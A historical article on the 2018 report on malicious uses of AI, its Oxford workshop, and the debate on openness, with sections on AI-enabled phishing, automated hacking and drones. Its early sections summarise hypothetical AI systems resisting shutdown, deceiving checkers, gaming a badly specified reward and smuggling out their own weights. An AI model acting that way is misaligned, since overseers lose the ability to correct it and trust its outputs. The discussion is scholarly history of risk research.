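# The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and the staged release of GPT-2

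## What AI-risk researchers worried about before 2017

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is a report on how people could deliberately use artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, and several worked at OpenAI, a research organisation in San Francisco. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write text. OpenAI held the full model back for fear of misuse and then released it in stages over nine months. The two episodes helped to make misuse a standard reason for limiting access to AI models. They were also something of a change for the people involved, because most earlier research on the dangers of advanced AI had dealt with harm that nobody intends.

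### Misuse, accidents and misalignment

Misuse means deliberately using AI to harm others, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help break into a power company's computers. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, for example when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits another vehicle. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives the example of a system whose confident answers satisfy the people checking them, although the system knows the answers are wrong.

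Writers in 2016 mostly used two categories, misuse and accidents, and counted harm from a badly specified goal as an accident. Much of that harm would now be classed as misalignment. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and "mistake" for cases where it does not realise that harm will follow. They also warn that the categories overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are all anyone needs to run a copy.

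Some harms fit none of these headings well. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that people who discuss risks in terms of misuse and accidents consider only the last step before the harm. They pointed to a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors.

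For a researcher deciding what to publish, though, it matters a lot whether someone intends the harm. Publishing helps when the danger is a faulty system, because more people can look for the fault, but it may also give someone with bad intentions the means to cause harm.

### Unintended behaviour as the main worry

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the fullest statement of the older worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book by the researcher who later led the 2018 report, sets out the two claims behind Bostrom's central argument. One is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The other is that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources, are useful for nearly every final goal. Together, the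 claims imply that a very capable system with a carelessly chosen goal would tend to resist being switched off and to compete with people for what they need to live.

In an interview with Oxford University Press, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom illustrated this with a superintelligent system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It might eliminate humans so that they could not turn it off, and might use the atoms in their bodies to make more paperclips. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an excerpt from the book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal better. Nobody in either example is malicious; the engineers and the sponsor want something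 harmless but fail to specify it.

Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the difficulty of making a very capable AI system do what people want. He also saw that the people themselves might be a problem. In a summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher explains that Bostrom separates two tasks. The sponsors of an AI project must make sure that their engineers serve the sponsors' interests, and the engineers must make sure that the AI serves theirs. Bostrom treats the sponsors' task as an ordinary management problem. The book concentrates on the engineers' task, which he treats as a new problem that could end in human extinction.

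The critics whom Brundage quoted disagreed with Bostrom about how capable AI could become and how suddenly, and their dispute did not concern its use by criminals. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could improve its AI much faster than the rest of the world. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity might stop machines at about the same limits that humans face.

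Researchers closer to everyday machine learning wanted problems they could run experiments on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that scenarios about superintelligence led to needless speculation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) instead covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It illustrates five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If its designers reward it for an office free of visible mess, it might cover the mess with something it cannot see through. While trying out mopping strategies, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

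"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives misuse one line, under the name "abuse", in a list of related topics near the end. A footnote distinguishes abuse from security. Security concerns attacks on someone else's AI, such as fooling a face-recognition system, while abuse concerns attacks made with the criminal's own AI, such as training a "smart hacker" program to break into websites. Dario Amodei and his colleagues had limited the paper to accidents from the start and called the other topics urgent, so the brief mention is not strong evidence that they neglected misuse. Amodei and one of his five co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt, later co-wrote the 2018 report.

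### The institutions

A handful of organisations hosted or funded many of the people who thought about these questions. Bostrom founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, studies dangers that could end or permanently cripple civilisation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised an open letter on AI research priorities in 2015. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers. The institute recommended a grant of $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy, with Bostrom as director (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*).

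Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, co-funded that round of grants. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. The group of people involved was small. Karnofsky (2016) described four authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy when he welcomed the paper on its behalf. Of the 26 people who signed the 2018 report, 15 listed the Oxford institute, the Cambridge centre, Open Philanthropy or OpenAI as an affiliation.

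In a review from about 2015, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy staff considered the chance that governments or others would use AI as a weapon or a means of social control. They wrote that this had "not been a major focus" for the most active organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, but that it might matter as much as losing control of an AI system. They credited the point to conversations with Amodei, who then worked at the Chinese company Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley.

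In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the potential damage from misuse was "nearly limitless" if AI sped up some other powerful technology enough. But he did not want misuse to dominate thinking about AI, just as it does not dominate thinking about other powerful technologies. He called for policy research and suggested starting with surveillance and drones. AI-risk researchers had therefore recognized misuse as a concern before 2017, but mostly as a subject that still needed work.

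### What researchers published, and why

Machine-learning researchers could publish their work at three levels. A paper describes the method and the results. Code lets others run the method without writing the program themselves. Trained weights let them skip the training too, which matters when training takes expensive computers and large datasets. In 2014, for instance, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford put the weights of their two best image-recognition networks online, and other groups built on them.

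Companies published their research almost as freely as universities did. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Openness let outsiders repeat a result and improve on it. Openness also benefited the companies. Researchers build a reputation by publishing, and the most talented young ones have the most to gain from it, so a laboratory that insisted on secrecy would have had trouble hiring them. A company could give its software away and profit from selling something the software made more valuable, such as technical support. Doing original research in the open also helped its staff understand and use what other laboratories found.

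OpenAI made openness part of its identity in its founding announcement of 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). It said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code and would share any patents with the world. The announcement does not mention trained weights.

Musk justified this policy in a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, saying that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no one person or small group could have "AI superpower". The misuse he had in mind was a monopoly of power. Wide distribution does not obviously protect against other dangers, such as a forger or thief using a freely available model.

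In an undated copy of its mission page in Open Philanthropy's files, OpenAI promised never to keep information private for private benefit, but expected in the long term to create formal processes for withholding technologies that raised safety concerns.

### Bostrom's case against full openness

Bostrom's reply to the enthusiasm for openness circulated as a technical report, Bostrom (2016), before the journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017. He favored openness for the near term. He listed possible abuses of AI, including cyberattacks, new tools for terrorists and assassins, and the surveillance of dissidents, but judged that economic benefits would probably outweigh them. He also thought AI might bring benefits in each of these areas. Better surveillance, for example, might suppress crime and terrorism. He would have made an exception to openness for the code of autonomous weapons.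 But basic research yields general methods with so many uses that he saw little chance of withholding only the harmful ones.

His objection concerned the last stage before superintelligence. If every laboratory has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, and the race tightens. Suppose installing reliable controls takes six months after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a long lead can wait and still finish first. In a close race, a careful team loses its lead to a less careful one, and the more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards. The same reasoning applies if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

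Bostrom weighed this against what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people who control advanced AI to use it for the common good. Openness helps here in the way Musk described, by making it harder for a small group to keep the benefits for itself. But Bostrom also saw a danger in wider access, because some future technology may favour attack over defence, such as a cheap engineered microbe that is very expensive to protect against. The more independent groups have access to such a technology, the more likely it is that one will release it, whether by accident, for blackmail or in war. The 2018 report covered the nearer dangers on his list, such as cyberattacks and the surveillance of dissidents, which he had expected the benefits of AI to outweigh.

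Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, partly because outsiders may catch dangers that a team has blinded itself to. He did not conclude that laboratories should work in secret. He also considered starting open and closing later, but noted that a laboratory free to close at any time cannot credibly promise to share. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, reported disagreement about openness both inside and outside the AI safety community, and found the fear of concentrated power justified.

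Bostrom defined openness mainly as releasing code and publishing ideas freely. He did not consider trained weights separately, but they change his analysis. Someone who has only the code still needs data and computing power to train a model. Releasing the weights removes most of that barrier for people who only want to use the model.

### Dual-use research and responsible disclosure

Other fields had already dealt with knowledge that posed an immediate danger. In computer security, a practice called responsible disclosure calls for people who find a flaw to tell those affected before publishing it, so that they can fix it. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could exploit the flaw to send people who typed in their bank's address to a fake site. Kaminsky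 privately told the main software makers, and in July they released fixes together on the same day. He planned to withhold the details for another month while network operators installed the fixes, but the details leaked after about two weeks.

The best-known dispute over dual-use research, meaning research that can be used for both good and harm, comes from biology. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. They wanted to know which mutations health authorities should watch for in the wild, but the same details might have helped someone start a pandemic. That December an American government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. Nobody had a working system for giving the details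 only to scientists who needed them, and in March 2012 the board reversed itself after reading revised manuscripts. Both papers appeared within months.

Kaminsky needed secrecy only until the vulnerable servers were repaired. The flu researchers had no repair to wait for, so they would have had to withhold their methods indefinitely or choose who could see them. Brundage and colleagues, whose report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, described AI as a dual-use technology and recommended studying responsible disclosure for flaws in AI systems. AI can present either situation. The owner of a face-recognition system can repair it once somebody reports how to fool it, but a program that writes convincing text for anyone who asks is working as intended, so its makers have no flaw to patch.

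## The 2017 Oxford workshop and the turn to deliberate misuse

The 2018 report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. Their institutes organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also in Cambridge. The workshop ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not who said it, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from an appendix to the report.

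### Two days in Oxford

Brundage and colleagues list 36 participants, 11 of whom gave the Oxford or the Cambridge institute as an affiliation. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark came from OpenAI and Helen Toner from Open Philanthropy. Employees of DeepMind, Google and Microsoft also attended, as did academics who worked on computer security, law and drones. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said in its notice of the workshop that the organisers had also invited experts in counter-terrorism and law enforcement, but nobody on the published list gives a police force or a government agency as an affiliation.

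The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that concentrated on risks few people had studied. In the afternoon the participants split into groups to work through areas of security and possible attacks, and then to discuss defences. A smaller group returned on the second day to decide what to do next. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which defensive measures seemed both useful and feasible. The vote guided the writing of the report, although the authors published no tally.

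A few of the discussions appear in the report. The participants considered computer chips that would stop anyone from copying a trained AI model without deleting the original, which would let an owner limit how many copies existed. Many doubted that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended, would work for complex AI systems.

The Cambridge notice gives four examples of what the organisers asked people to consider: automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons, and the political problems of owning and regulating advanced AI. The first three became major subjects of the report, but not the fourth, which is close to what Bostrom called the political problem.

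Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other specialists. Of the report's 26 authors, 16 were among the workshop's 36 participants. The authors note in the introduction that not every participant endorses every finding, and they also admit to "many disagreements" among themselves. OpenAI announced the report on 20 February 2018, a year to the day after the workshop ended.

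### The authors and their money

Seven authors listed the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation, four the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, three OpenAI and one Open Philanthropy. The report lists its authors in order of contribution, and six of the first seven came from those four organisations. The exception was Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. The Future of Life Institute supplied part of the funding.

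The remaining authors brought knowledge that the AI-risk institutes mostly lacked:

- **Cybersecurity.** Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar worked at Endgame, a security company. They had trained a program to alter malicious software until a machine-learning detector no longer recognised it.
- **Drones and defence.** Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen worked at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Scharre had written about how an enemy could subvert autonomous weapons, and Allen had co-written a 2017 study of AI and American national security.
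- **Law and politics.** Rebecca Crootof, at Yale, had written about the legal treatment of autonomous weapons. Thomas Zeitzoff, at American University, studied how social media changes conflict.
- **Digital rights.** Eckersley's organisation defends privacy and free expression online. It also ran a project that tracked AI performance, from which the report takes its graph of progress in image recognition.

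Some people outside the four organisations had also worked on AI risk. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville had worked for years on how to control very capable systems. So people already concerned with AI risk led the project, formed a clear majority, and recruited security specialists.

### What the authors left out

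*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or tampers with someone else's AI, to undermine another party's security. The authors judged harm from the victim's point of view, so a government that uses AI to track dissidents falls within the report's scope even if its officials think they are keeping order. The report covers only technology that already existed, at least as an early demonstration, or was plausible within five years.

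These limits excluded algorithmic bias, such as a hiring program marking down women, because it is not deliberate. They also excluded indirect harm, such as unrest after mass unemployment. Dangers that arise between parties with no wish to hurt anyone were left out too, including a race in which AI developers cut corners on safety to stay ahead. That race had been central to Bostrom's case against full openness. Stuart Armstrong, lead author on the paper that the report cites about such races, had attended the workshop.

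The authors called the indirect dangers and the dangers of competition "real, important, and urgent", so they left them out to divide the work, and the omission is little evidence of what they feared most. In *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, Haydn Belfield, one of the Cambridge authors, called the report's subject AI security to distinguish it from work on accidents, which he called AI safety.

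Because of the time limit, the authors barely discuss superintelligence. They cite a survey in which most AI researchers thought machines would probably outperform humans at every task in the survey within fifty years, but don't return to the subject until a short passage in the conclusion.

### Present danger and preparation

For many people at the Future of Humanity Institute, this was an odd use of a year, because fraudulent emails and armed drones looked like small problems compared with human extinction. In an interview for Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), Brundage said a lot of them reasoned that extinction would destroy all the value of humanity's future, so lowering the chance of it by even 0.1% would be worth a huge amount, even though the AI in question might be centuries away.

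In public, the authors mostly justified the report by saying that the danger had arrived. The press release, University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, refers to a "clear and present danger". In it Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says that hype about AI had outstripped fact for decades but no longer did. There was some evidence for this. The best image-recognition systems had improved from about 70% accuracy to 98% in about five years, passing the human score of 95%. Access had widened too. As Belfield pointed out, a newcomer could take an online course, download a trained system and rent the computing power to run it.

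While Brundage and his colleagues were writing the report, people began using AI to put other people's faces into pornographic videos, which became known as deepfakes. Brundage told Y Combinator that the draft already covered fake videos as a general problem, and that they added something about deepfakes afterwards. This was a good sign for the forecast, but deepfakes cannot have prompted the workshop, which took place before they appeared. Many of the other dangers remained guesses. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues concede that many worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks were hypothetical, and recommend staging mock attacks to find out how much skill a real one would take.

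*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had better grounds for saying that the subject lacked a general study. Misuse had come up in a congressional hearing, a White House workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report, but nobody had yet examined AI and malicious intent as a whole. That was a decent reason to write the report, but it does not explain why it was written by researchers worried about human extinction rather than by computer-security experts, who might have seemed the obvious choice.

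Brundage gave a possible answer in the same interview, saying that dealing with nearer problems might "set a positive precedent" for later ones. It might also create a community with practical experience, contacts with policymakers and expertise inside governments. On this view, a laboratory that learns to check its research for misuse while its models are weak will have people and procedures in place when its models are strong.

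He went further in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast that the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2019, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2. He said that short-term and long-term problems plausibly involve the same actors and perhaps the same policy steps, such as connecting AI laboratories and managing computing power.

These remarks are good evidence of what Brundage believed in 2018 and 2019, but weaker evidence of why he helped to organise a workshop in 2017. He was speaking about near-term work in general, and in the first interview he said only that it "might turn out" this way. The report does call for preparation to begin before AI becomes more capable, but the future danger it names there is more powerful misuse. It does not present the fight against misuse as practice for controlling an AI with goals of its own. It is a reasonable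 inference, but only an inference, that the authors partly intended it as practice.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

Researchers who worried about superintelligence also had a reputation problem. In October 2016, four months before the workshop, Seth Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had received the subject poorly. He quoted Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who called it a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

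Baum (2018) later named the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He thought emphasising near-term AI was often an advantage, because AI researchers and policymakers cared about it more. Misuse was a promising subject in that respect, since a general with no interest in Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment may well want to hear about drone swarms.

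The authors wanted more people involved in the discussion, and one of the report's four main recommendations is to bring in more kinds of experts. In OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), Clark, Michael Page and Amodei wrote that the organisation had spent two years working out its internal policies and would now start "engaging a wider audience". Clark told 80,000 Hours that he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends and their effects to policymakers and others. Belfield reported that the authors consulted several governments, companies and civil society groups after publication.

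But none of them said they had picked misuse to win allies, and the report would have been a strange way to win over critics like Crawford. Many of those critics cared most about bias and unfair decisions by systems already in use, a subject the report excluded, noting that it had so far received more attention than deliberate harm. If the report was meant to win allies, the intended allies were people in security and government.

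Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) also argued for cooperation with the other camp in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They thought it was a mistake to treat near- and long-term concerns as unconnected. They argued that researchers with long-term worries should pay attention to current issues, because the policies, collaborations and lines of research set up now could greatly affect what happens later. Those who work on current problems could use the other side's experience in forecasting and in planning for unlikely events. Stephen Cave directed the Leverhulme centre, so the article comes from the heads of two of the three institutions behind the workshop. It argues well for bridging the gap, but it appeared two years after the workshop and cannot show what the organisers were thinking at the time.

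Brundage gave Y Combinator an example of the overlap. Researchers who want to know why a program refused someone a loan are developing ways to make AI systems transparent. If these methods also worked on far more capable systems, which is an open question, a country could prove to its rivals that its AI was not built to attack them, much as inspections have let governments check that others were obeying arms-control treaties. Tim Hwang, the other guest, noted that writers on very advanced AI usually assume such systems would be too complex to hold to account.

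Even if the problems share tools, people can still disagree about which should come first. Brundage acknowledged that some people saw the two camps as competing for funding and media attention, but he thought they exaggerated the competition. Baum wanted to replace the division between the camps with one between people who build AI out of intellectual interest and people who build it to benefit society.

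The dispute continued into 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper published by the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) oppose building policy around superintelligence. They say they take the long-term risks of powerful AI seriously, but they argue that extreme positions, whether hopeful or fearful, get in the way of governing AI effectively. This objection is milder than calling the whole subject a distraction, but it still concerns where attention should go.

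### An added subject

The link between misuse and the older worries is clearest in the report's conclusion. There Brundage and colleagues look beyond their five-year limit to very capable systems that take little expertise to build or run. Because such systems can serve many goals, someone could hack or develop one and give it a dangerous purpose. The authors call this a "just add your own goals" property and cite a page of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

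Bostrom had used the idea that intelligence can serve almost any goal to warn of mistakes by well-meaning designers. The report uses the same idea to warn of deliberate misuse, since a machine that can serve almost any goal can also serve a criminal's. A reader could accept all of Bostrom's argument and still worry about misuse.

The authors' other activities fit this reading. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Shahar Avin on NonProphets podcast* (2017) describes an interview that Avin recorded in September 2017, while the report was in preparation. He discussed why general intelligence might be hard to control, the greatest threats to human survival, and the use of AI to undermine political security. Amodei's concern about misuse also predated his paper on accidents. In the same month as the Oxford workshop, researchers from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes attended another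 meeting at Arizona State University on how AI might go wrong. The Cambridge centre reported that the meeting had produced ideas for joining AI safety and cybersecurity.

The authors seem to have added misuse to their concerns without dropping the earlier ones, since none of the main authors said in 2017 or 2018 that accidents or misalignment had turned out to matter less than they used to think.

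Brundage did revise his views on a related point, telling 80,000 Hours in 2019 that the distinction between short-term and long-term issues was "super overblown" and that he had been guilty of spreading it himself. He thought it rested largely on an overconfident belief that AI would hardly matter until it suddenly mattered enormously, whereas the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual change. If he was right, researchers could not wait for a single decisive moment before becoming careful about what they released.

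## How the 2018 report argued that AI changes attacks

Brundage and colleagues listed six properties of AI that matter for security. From these they derived three changes in attacks that people, companies and governments should expect if nobody developed adequate defences.

### Six properties

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | The same system or knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends | A program that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them and the people who exploit them |
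| Efficient and scalable | Once trained, a system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and extra computing power or extra copies let it do the task many more times | One face-recognition system can watch many cameras for much less than human analysts would cost |
| Able to exceed human ability | A system may do a task better than any person can | Chess and Go programs beat the best players |
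| Increasing anonymity and psychological distance | An attacker no longer has to meet, watch or stand near the victim | An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be at the scene |
| Quick to spread | Other people can easily copy software and research findings, although hardware may cost them more | Researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks |
| Open to new vulnerabilities | AI systems fail in ways that people never would | A few altered pixels can make a self-driving car misread a picture of a stop sign |

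The argument depends on dual use, because an attacker would have no interest in an AI system with no harmful applications. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers may not be able to avoid the problem by working only on harmless systems. For example, an autonomous drone that delivers parcels may differ little from one that delivers explosives.

"Efficient" here describes a system that is already trained. The report noted that people still learned most tasks from much less data and experience than machines needed, so efficiency mainly helps attackers who can get hold of a trained system.

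The vulnerabilities of AI systems were a fairly new subject in 2018. An attacker can poison a system's training data by planting examples that teach it to make mistakes. An adversarial example, such as the altered stop sign, is an input designed to make a trained system misread it. Attackers can also exploit a badly specified goal, like that of the mess-hiding robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which the report cited on this point.

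### Three effects

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI would expand existing threats by letting more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. Cheap systems that spread quickly would let more people afford an attack. Scalable systems would let those who could already afford one attack much more often. Once each attempt cost very little, attackers could also make money from victims who were previously too poor or too obscure to be worth targeting.

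*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also argued that anonymity and distance would make some people more willing to attack. It noted that military drone pilots often develop post-traumatic stress even though they kill from far away, and that the owner of a fully autonomous weapon would not even have to see the victim. The idea is plausible but thinly supported. The pilots carried out the strikes, so their stress is poor evidence of how many would-be attackers hold back because they would have to watch.

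AI would also introduce new threats, some of them from systems doing what people cannot. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice well enough to fool the stranger's family, but companies were already starting to sell software that could learn to imitate voices. No team of people could steer every drone in a large swarm. Nobody can send commands to malicious software on a computer with no outside connection, so the software has to act alone, as Stuxnet did when it disrupted Iran's nuclear programme.

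Other new threats would come from the weaknesses of AI systems. If a company's robots all run the same software, an input that fools one may fool all of them at once. In the report's worst case, an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons might turn them on civilians or friendly forces.

Finally, the report expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit a weakness in an AI system. Attackers usually have to choose between a few careful attacks and many careless ones. A system that does careful work with little human labour would largely remove this trade-off, so careful attacks would become the norm. Attacks on AI systems also depend partly on what the victims use. An attacker can fool a machine-learning virus detector only where somebody has installed one, so some of the added danger would come from using AI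 for defence.

### The phishing calculation

The report's main example was phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get information or money. Ordinary phishing sends the same message to huge numbers of people, and very few fall for it. In spear phishing, the attacker studies one person and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works much more often, but the research and writing take skilled labour.

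That labour used to protect most people. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) asked why only a small fraction of the internet's close to two billion users seemed to come to harm each year, even though they often neglected basic precautions. He distinguished attacks that take about the same effort however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for every victim. An attacker who makes an effort for every victim reaches far fewer people, and so has to find victims who are worth much more than average.

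The reasoning fits a simple rule. An attack pays when

success rate × value of a victim > cost per target.

Suppose, for illustration, that one target in ten falls for a spear-phishing message and that each message costs $50 to research and write. The attacker spends $500 per success, so only victims worth more than $500 are profitable. If AI cuts the cost of a message to $1, the attacker spends $10 per success and can profit from anyone worth more than that. To raise the threshold back to $500, defenders would have to cut the success rate from 10% to 0.2%.

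*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a report from Microsoft's research arm, describes an attack that was too expensive to be worthwhile. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally let an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. A program that reads people's public posts might find out many of those names for almost nothing.

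The message is only part of an attacker's costs, though. Herley argued in *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* that criminals must also find suitable targets and turn their access into money. Suppose getting the money out costs another $100 for each successful attack. Cheaper messages then lower the threshold from $600 to $110, a factor of about 5.5, rather than from $500 to $10, a factor of 50. If AI doesn't help criminals move stolen money, the number of victims may grow less than it would under the simple rule.

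### Digital security

The report's main concern about computer networks was that AI would ease a limit on attackers by doing their skilled work. Attackers need people to write convincing messages, look for flaws in software and change malicious programs until security products stop recognising them. Defenders were also short of skilled people, with 82% of decision-makers reporting a shortage in a survey of public and private organisations in eight countries.

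The best evidence on phishing came from an experiment at the security company ZeroFox. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) described a program that chose Twitter users who seemed valuable or easy to fool, picked a subject from each person's own posts and wrote a short message with a link. The researchers sent 90 messages with harmless links, and every link had a visit within two days. Some visitors were programs, because social media sites automatically check posted links. Seymour and Tully counted 30% of the clicks as human and thought another 36% probably were, so they put the success rate between 30% and 66%. Earlier studies had found rates of 5% to 14% for mass phishing and 45% for spear phishing by hand.

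A later paper, by Seymour and Tully (2018), in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, adds a two-hour contest between the program and one person, who sent ready-made messages to a particular group of users:

| | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 819 | 129 |
| Messages per minute | 6.85 | 1.075 |
| Clicks, at most | 275 | 49 |
| Clicks per target, at most | 34% | 38% |

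The person got slightly more clicks per message, but the program got more in total because it sent more than six times as many messages. This is what Brundage and colleagues meant by efficiency. But the experiment was small, and an attacker needs more than a click to steal a password. Twitter also suited the program, since its users put up with clumsy English that might have looked suspicious in an email from a colleague.

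As an example of automated hacking, the report cited the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the American military research agency DARPA held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven machines competed for more than eight hours to find flaws in software that was new to them. According to DARPA (2016), they had to repair their own copies within seconds, instead of the usual months, and find weaknesses in their opponents' systems before the opponents fixed them. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the scoring multiplied each machine's points by how well it kept its software available. A hasty repair that broke the program could therefore do more harm than the flaw, as it can in a real company.

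The winning machine, Mayhem, then played against people at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last of 15. It scored 72,047 points to the winning team's 113,555, but finished less than 2% behind the team above it. LegitBS (2016), which organised the contest, said that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. Mike Walker, who ran the Challenge for DARPA, had said beforehand that anything but last place would be shocking. Brundage and colleagues admitted that Mayhem had done poorly against people but expected such systems to improve rapidly.

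All this evidence came from tests. The report said that no publicly documented attack was known to have used AI, but that an investigator might be unable to tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI system had produced a successful phishing campaign. In a survey at Black Hat, another security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

In one of the report's invented scenarios, better tools for finding software flaws at first make large companies and parts of Western governments safer. After a year or two, criminal groups in eastern Europe adopt the tools and release a program called WannaLaugh, which locks people's devices and demands €300 to unlock them. Computers with up-to-date software mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household gadgets do not, and tens of millions of people have to pay. The emergency measures that finally stop the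 program ruin millions more devices.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mostly considered defences that already existed. Companies could pay outsiders to report flaws, run automatic tests on their own software and use machine learning to notice unusual activity on their networks. The report was sceptical of teaching people to be careful, since most users remained vulnerable to simple attacks after years of warnings. It rated large central services more highly. Google's spam filter, for example, protects people who know nothing about security, and it improves because Google can learn from so many users' mail. But a central service is also a tempting target, and attackers can buy a security product and study each update to see what it still misses.

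### Physical security

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that autonomous machines would let one person do physical damage that had previously taken a group, and do it from far away. Countries with cruise missiles could already strike precisely at a distance. Cheap robots were giving a similar ability to people with very little money, and software that steered the robots would remove each one's need for a pilot.

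The Islamic State had attacked with hobby drones carrying explosives, and Hamas had used drones too. People flew these by remote control, so the attacks are good evidence that terrorists will use cheap hardware but only indirect evidence about AI. The report acknowledged that this threat existed independently of AI. It argued that AI would make the threat worse, based on how the technology was developing. Drones that had been unstable and hard to fly a decade earlier could now steady themselves, and anyone could download software for detecting faces, planning a route or coordinating a group of robots. Americans had registered more than 670,000 drones with the Federal Aviation Administration in 2016 and 2017.

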